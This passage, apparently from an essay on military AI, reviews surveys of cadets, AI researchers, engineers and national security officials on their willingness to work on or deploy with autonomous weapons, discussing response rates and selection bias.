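Galliott and Wyatt had a much larger military sample. In early 2019 they surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They asked how willing each would be to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, and described four robots with increasing freedom:

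1. A human operator controls every function. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
2. The robot performs some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control. Unwillingness rose to 6%.
3. The robot makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in areas that people have defined in advance. A slim majority, 51.7%, were still willing or somewhat willing.
4. The robot meets common definitions of a fully autonomous weapon. Only 13.2% were fully willing.

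Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" of cadets would not deploy with the fourth robot, but their own figures show slightly less than half. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt may have added the cadets who were unsure, as they do in a footnote about the third robot. The cadets were still far more reluctant about the fourth robot than the first.

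In forming their views, over 86% of the cadets considered accuracy in identifying targets important, and 83% considered safety important. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, but accountability to only 59.4%. Between 83% and 89% cared about reducing harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12% gave the same weight to reducing harm to enemy combatants. Most of the cadets were therefore worried about the problems Hawley and Scharre described, but Sparrow's concern for the humanity of the enemy would probably have persuaded few of them.

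Willingness to deploy beside a robot doesn't necessarily show approval of it, though. A cadet might refuse to serve next to a machine that can shoot by itself but gladly send it into an enemy trench alone. Another might accept the posting out of duty and still want a treaty restricting such weapons. The cadets were also trainees with little command experience, unlike the generals who argued with Kendall.

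### AI researchers and software engineers

Published AI researchers were the most firmly opposed. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had presented papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

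Many said they would act on this view. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. These are predictions, and people tend to overestimate their own courage. Thousands of Google employees did act, by signing a letter against Project Maven. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9% opposed it.

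Only 17% of the researchers replied, which leaves a lot of room for error. The 58% of respondents who strongly objected make up about 10% of everyone contacted. That would be the true figure for the whole group if nobody who ignored the survey strongly objected, and it would rise to 93% if they all did. Neither extreme is likely. Zhang and colleagues compared the people who replied with those who did not and found no worrying differences, although those who replied were more likely to be academics and their work was cited somewhat less.

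These researchers' attitudes also differed greatly from those of the defence community. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), trust in the American military to develop AI in the public interest averaged 0.73 among those working in the United States, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

People who build AI for companies viewed the Pentagon more favourably. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed American AI professionals between March and May 2020. The title of their report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, quotes two of the answers. 38% were positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Over half had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and they tended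 to be more positive.

CSET did not ask respondents whether they would build autonomous weapons. The closest question was about a project to help soldiers fight better with augmented-reality headsets. Of the 19 people who saw the version for American forces, eight (42%) were willing to work on it, compared with 86% of those asked about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief. These groups were small because CSET received only 160 replies to about 4,000 invitations and divided the respondents among several versions of the question.

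The research organisation RAND came closest to surveying defence technologists. Its survey of 1,178 people, conducted between December 2020 and April 2021, included engineers at traditional defence contractors, unlike the other surveys. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, found that most people in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects. RAND's respondents were less comfortable when a scenario involved lethal force or lacked human oversight.

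RAND's response rate was about 1%, even lower than CSET's. Two Pentagon offices paid for the work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. That funding might have put off engineers who dislike the military, although CSET tested an invitation that didn't mention defence and found no noticeable difference in response.

### How far this reaches into the defence community

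Across the surveys, cadets, researchers and engineers distinguished between kinds of military AI, and were less comfortable the closer a machine came to killing someone by itself. Defence technologists were probably not completely different, since most of those who spoke publicly made the same distinction. Selva, for example, wanted machines to defend computer networks but not to decide whom to kill.

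The percentages themselves don't apply to staff at weapons firms, because people choose their employers. Someone who strongly objects to weapons is unlikely to apply to Raytheon, and objectors who do work there may leave. At firms that have made weapons for decades, this selection has been happening all along. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 74 in every 100 researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons to some degree, and that 31 of those 74 would resign or threaten to. If all 31 left, a survey of the remaining 69 would find 43 opposed, or 62%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

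It is also unclear how experience changes people's views. CSET found that people who had worked on Pentagon projects liked them more, but they may have taken the work because they already liked the idea. Hawley worked with the Patriot missile system for decades and became more worried about automation, while Canning, who worked for the Navy for years, wanted more of it.

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people much closer in rank to Selva and Kendall. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that they included former under secretaries and retired generals, and that 93% had worked on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, supported the survey.

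In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This reveals little about their views on drones, since an official can insist that a human decide on a nuclear launch and still want a warship's guns to fire automatically. The answers about rules are more relevant. More than a third of respondents called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating nobody gave to any other risk. A norm can be a code of conduct as well as a treaty, so even these officials may have disagreed about whether to ban anything.
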